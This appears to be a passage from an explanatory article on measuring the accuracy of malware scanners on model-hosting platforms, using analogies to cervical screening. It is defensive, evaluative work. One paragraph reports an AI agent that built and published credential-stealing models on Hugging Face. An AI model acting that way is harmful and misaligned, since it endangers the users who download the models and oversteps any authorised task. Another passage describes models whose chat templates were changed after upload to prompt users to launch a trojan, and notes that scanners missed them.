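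Dangerous files are even rarer among those the scanner cleared, so rereading cleared files is as inefficient as the random audits used to estimate prevalence. Rereading a small number is still worthwhile because it may reveal a kind of danger the scanner wasn't built to find.

### Planting test files

Planted test files measure missed cases with less work, because the platform already knows which files should be flagged. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page links to a simple example, a repository with a harmless file of the kind that antivirus companies have agreed to detect. If a scanner fails to flag this file, something is broken, but flagging it doesn't show how well the scanner recognises real malware.

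To measure the screen's sensitivity, the platform should base its test files on recent attacks and send them through the normal upload process, while blocking anyone from downloading them. The payload should contact only a server that the platform controls. A file that only prints a message would be a poor test of a scanner like ModelShield, which is designed to ignore harmless behaviour. If the platform tests 60 such files and the screen catches them all, its sensitivity to attacks of those kinds is probably at least 95%. The platform should also mix some of the files in with the real flags it sends to human reviewers.

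Uploaders adapt to scanners, so a platform has to keep remeasuring accuracy.

### Appeals and a log of misses

Appeals reveal some false positives. Hugging Face lets users contest a moderation decision by email, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Under EU law, a user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to a certified outside body.

The number of appeals is a poor estimate of the number of mistakes. If the platform wrongly labels 139 models and one uploader in 20 appeals, it will receive only about seven appeals. Nobody appeals when a scanner wrongly clears a malicious file. Appeals are more useful for finding faulty rules, for instance when several uploaders complain in the same week that the same harmless function was flagged.

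A platform can audit its missed cases the way English health districts audited women with cervical cancer. Sasieni reports in *Estimating the efficacy of screening by auditing smear histories of women* that 41% of those under 70 with fully invasive cancer had not had a smear within five years. Another 11% had apparently had inadequate follow-up after an abnormal smear. Neither failure explains the remaining 48%, some of whom may have had a misread smear or a fast-growing cancer. England and Wales have audited cervical cancers nationally since April 2007, and the audit includes an estimated 96% of cases in women aged 30 to 69, according to *Is cervical screening preventing adenocarcinoma and adenosquamous carcinoma of the cervix?*.

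A platform could keep a similar log of every dangerous artifact that a user or outside researcher finds first. Each entry should record whether a scanner successfully read the file, whether it flagged the file, and whether anyone reviewed the flag. More reviewers would help with unreviewed flags but not with file formats that no scanner supports.

### Stopping rules with dates

People who have spent a year building a screen are badly placed to judge whether it does more harm than good, so they should write the rule for stopping it before they start. With the invented costs used earlier, a public warning label is worthwhile only if more than 0.3% of labelled models are dangerous. The platform could announce that it will remove the labels on June 30 if reviewers have opened 1,000 randomly chosen flags by then and found nothing dangerous. By the rule of three, that result would put the PPV below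 0.3%. At 141 flags a day, the sample would take only about a week to collect, so a lack of data shouldn't delay the decision.

### Counting harm instead of flags

The number of dangerous artifacts found is a bad measure of success because it depends on how hard people look. In England, registrations of cervical carcinoma in situ, an abnormality that has not yet invaded other tissue, rose from about 10 to 80 per 100,000 women between 1971 and the mid-1990s. They rose roughly in step with the number of smears, and for most of that time invasive cervical cancer did not decline.

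Two cases from November 2026 show how counting malicious repositories can mislead. In the first, JFrog found that an AI agent had published models designed to steal login credentials. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). In the second, the five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found had 2,428 downloads. Counting repositories makes the first case look more than twice as serious as the second.

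Downloads before removal are a better measure, though still an imperfect one. Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 "victims", but the post itself acknowledges that downloads are not people. Nobody knows how many computers were infected, as KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out. Ideally, a platform would estimate the harm it averted:

harm averted = downloads prevented × share of downloads that cause harm × average loss

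It can't observe any of these numbers directly, but it can estimate the first by comparing models it caught sooner with similar ones it caught later. Surveys of people who downloaded a malicious file could help estimate the other two.

### How quickly ModelShield found real malware

Ali and Case describe only two of the original 41 malicious models as real-world malware, and only two of the 105 that ModelShield found between its main scan and August 2026. They report how long three of these four had been online.

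| Model | Time online before detection | Downloads by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse shell posing as a Qwen2 model | Three days | 108 |
| Program posing as a MiniLM model that opened a command shell | Under one hour | 126 |
| Credential thief posing as a Llama model | Three hours | Not stated |

ModelShield found the fake MiniLM model at least 72 times faster than the fake Qwen2 model, but the MiniLM model already had more downloads when it was found. Detection time alone is therefore a poor guide to exposure. Some of the 126 downloads may have come from automated systems that copy or scan every new model. Hugging Face could check this in its records, which outside researchers cannot see.

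Users can still download a dangerous file after it is detected, until the platform blocks it. Hugging Face took up to two days to remove the reverse shell after Ali and Case reported it. A platform should record the time and download count when it flags a file and again when it blocks it.

### Lead-time and length bias

Measuring time from the moment of detection can make a useless screen look effective. Suppose someone uploads a malicious model on Monday and it infects its first user on Friday. Without a scanner, a researcher discovers the model on Thursday. With a scanner, the platform flags it on Monday, but no reviewer opens the flag until Saturday. The platform can report that it detects malware four days before the first infection instead of one, although the same user still gets infected on Friday. Epidemiologists call this lead-time bias, and measuring from the date of upload avoids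 it.

Cervical screening in England shows how earlier testing shifts the figures. In 2012, England lowered the age at which women are first invited from 25 to 24 and a half. Gilham and Peto (2025) report in *Is elimination of cervical cancer in sight in England?* that diagnoses rose among women aged 20 to 24 and fell by a matching amount among those aged 25 to 29. Doctors were finding many of the same cancers slightly earlier.

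Length bias arises because periodic tests are more likely to find cases that last longer. Suppose 100 obscure malicious models stay online for months and get two downloads each, while 100 popular ones get 50 downloads each in a single day before users report them. A weekly scan finds all of the obscure models but only about 14 of the popular ones. The models it finds average eight downloads, compared with 50 for those it misses. These averages would be the same if nobody had acted on any of the scan's flags, so the difference doesn't show that the scan prevented downloads.

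The platform can avoid both biases by comparing all dangerous models under one policy with all of them under another, as long as it counts the models the same way each time.

### What a randomised or staggered rollout could show

By 1988 England was inviting women nationwide for cervical screening, which left researchers no unscreened region for comparison. There was also no randomised trial that had properly evaluated the smear test, so Quinn and colleagues relied on evidence from the Nordic countries, where very different screening policies had led to sharply different trends. A platform can plan its comparison before it starts screening.

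Leaving known malware online as a control group would be wrong, but a platform that cannot afford to run an expensive test on every upload could randomly choose which uploaders' files get it. Half of all uploaders would have their files tested before publication, and the other half would get only the existing scan. Randomizing by uploader instead of by file keeps each uploader's batches in the same group. The platform would keep copies of all uploads and later run the expensive test on both groups, so that it counts dangerous models equally well in each. It could then compare how many times the dangerous models in each group were downloaded before removal.

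The trial would be slow to show whether the new test reduces downloads of malicious models, because few of them get downloaded. Only six of the 41 that ModelShield found in its 42-day main scan had any downloads by the end of the scan. At that rate, the control half would include about 13 downloaded malicious models after six months. If the new test cut that number in half, the difference could easily be due to chance. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting such an effect would take almost two years. It would show much sooner how long honest uploaders have to wait and how many hours reviewers spend per malicious model found.

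In a staggered rollout, the platform extends the test to one randomly chosen group of uploaders after another until all are covered. Comparing the covered groups with those still waiting helps separate the effect of the test from other changes over the same months.

A simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of a change in screening. England raised the age at first invitation from 20 to 25 in 2004, and the death rate from cervical cancer among women aged 25 to 29 rose by 77% between 2000–2004 and 2010–2014. Gilham and Peto blame mainly the later start, but they also think HPV, the virus behind cervical cancer, was becoming more common, and national figures cannot cleanly separate the two causes. England would have had better evidence if it had changed the age in different regions at different times.

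### Two models that changed after upload

A model that is safe to use when it is uploaded can become dangerous within days. An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the five models in Düzgün's report on November 22 and 24, 2026. Each file had a hidden Windows trojan but a harmless chat template. On November 26 the account replaced both templates so that each model would start every answer with a command that would start the trojan if the user ran it.

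Düzgün scanned the platform the same day. The two Mir2k models were still online on November 27, when they had 1,488 and 458 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Hugging Face had disabled all five by November 29. Every copy of the Mir2k models contains the trojan, but copies downloaded before November 26 lack the instruction to start it, so the download totals overstate how many users saw that instruction.

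Scanning each file only once would miss such a change. Hugging Face scans after every commit, which is the right trigger for an altered file. An earlier version of its documentation said visits to a repository's page also triggered scans, which would mean popular models were scanned more often, but the July 2026 version mentions only commits.

A new scan helps only if the scanner can detect the danger. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the altered files. KIberblick, citing Hugging Face's documentation, reports that the platform's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, which would exclude many language models. A scanner that checked for programs hidden after the weights could have caught both models on the day they arrived.

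Disabling a repository doesn't remove existing copies. On November 29, KIberblick found a file identical to one of the other three malicious models on Ollama, another site that distributes models. It had been downloaded 173 times. A platform that removes a file should therefore send the file's digital fingerprint to other platforms and warn the users who downloaded it.

### Choosing how often to rescan

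Files that haven't changed also need rescanning, because an improved scanner may catch what an older one missed. Suppose a full rescan costs *K* and the platform runs one every *T* days. Dangerous models that the upload scan missed, but a later scan would catch, arrive at a rate of *λ* per day. Each gets *d* downloads a day, and each download does an average harm of *h*. Such a model waits *T* / 2 days on average for the next rescan, so:

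daily cost = *K* / *T* + *λ* × *d* × *h* × *T* / 2

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where the two are equal:

best interval = √(2*K* / (*λ* × *d* × *h*))

Mir2k's two models averaged roughly 200 downloads a day each. Suppose one such model gets past the upload scan each month, and each download causes $1 of harm on average. Running ModelShield on all 3.27 million repositories would cost about $3,200 at the rental price used earlier, so the best interval between full scans would be about 31 days. Fickling averages 0.21 seconds per model, so a full scan would cost about $38 and the best interval would be three to four days. These figures assume that the platform stores its verdicts on unchanged files, so reviewers see only new flags.

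The harm per download is a guess, but an error in it changes the best rescan interval only by the square root of the error. If the true harm is four times higher, the best interval is half as long. The same formula applies to groups of models, and a model with a hundred times as many downloads should be rescanned ten times as often.

Some companies already scan more often than this. JFrog scans public models every few hours. Hugging Face, in partnership with VirusTotal, continuously scans more than 2.2 million public repositories, according to Plushcap's *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*. In the Mir2k case, though, Düzgün found the altered models within a day and Hugging Face took up to three days to disable them, so a faster response to the report would have saved more time than more frequent scans.

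### Accuracy reports under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish data on their content moderation at least once a year, and very large platforms to do so twice a year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). For automated moderation, Article 15 requires services to describe their tools and the tools' purpose, give indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error, and list any safeguards. The first reports to use a common, machine-readable format came out in February 2026.

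Accuracy figures can be hard to interpret. Unity, which makes software for building video games, lists 856,035 fully automated measures in its *Digital Services Act* report, with a "rate of accuracy" of 93.10%. That implies about 59,000 errors, but the rate alone doesn't show how many were wrongful removals and how many were missed violations. The measures include automated reviews that found nothing wrong. If fewer than 6.9% of the items broke the rules, a program that approved everything would have been more accurate.

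Platforms also have to send the Commission a statement of reasons when they restrict content. Its public database received more than 3.7 billion of these in six months. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) used 439 million of them to study how platforms automate moderation. The statements cover only content that a platform acted on, so they cannot show how much it missed.

Model platforms used to receive little attention from regulators, but that is changing. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) found that the platforms largely regulated themselves and fell between the EU's platform rules and its AI rules. In July 2026, the European Commission said it was examining a research report alleging that Hugging Face gives access to tools for generating child sexual abuse material, and pointed to the Digital Services Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face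 on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page gives no error rates, but the platform publishes its scan results for individual files. These results are more useful than a single accuracy rate because outsiders can check them. Qin and colleagues did so and found that all 21 "unsafe" labels in their sample were wrong.
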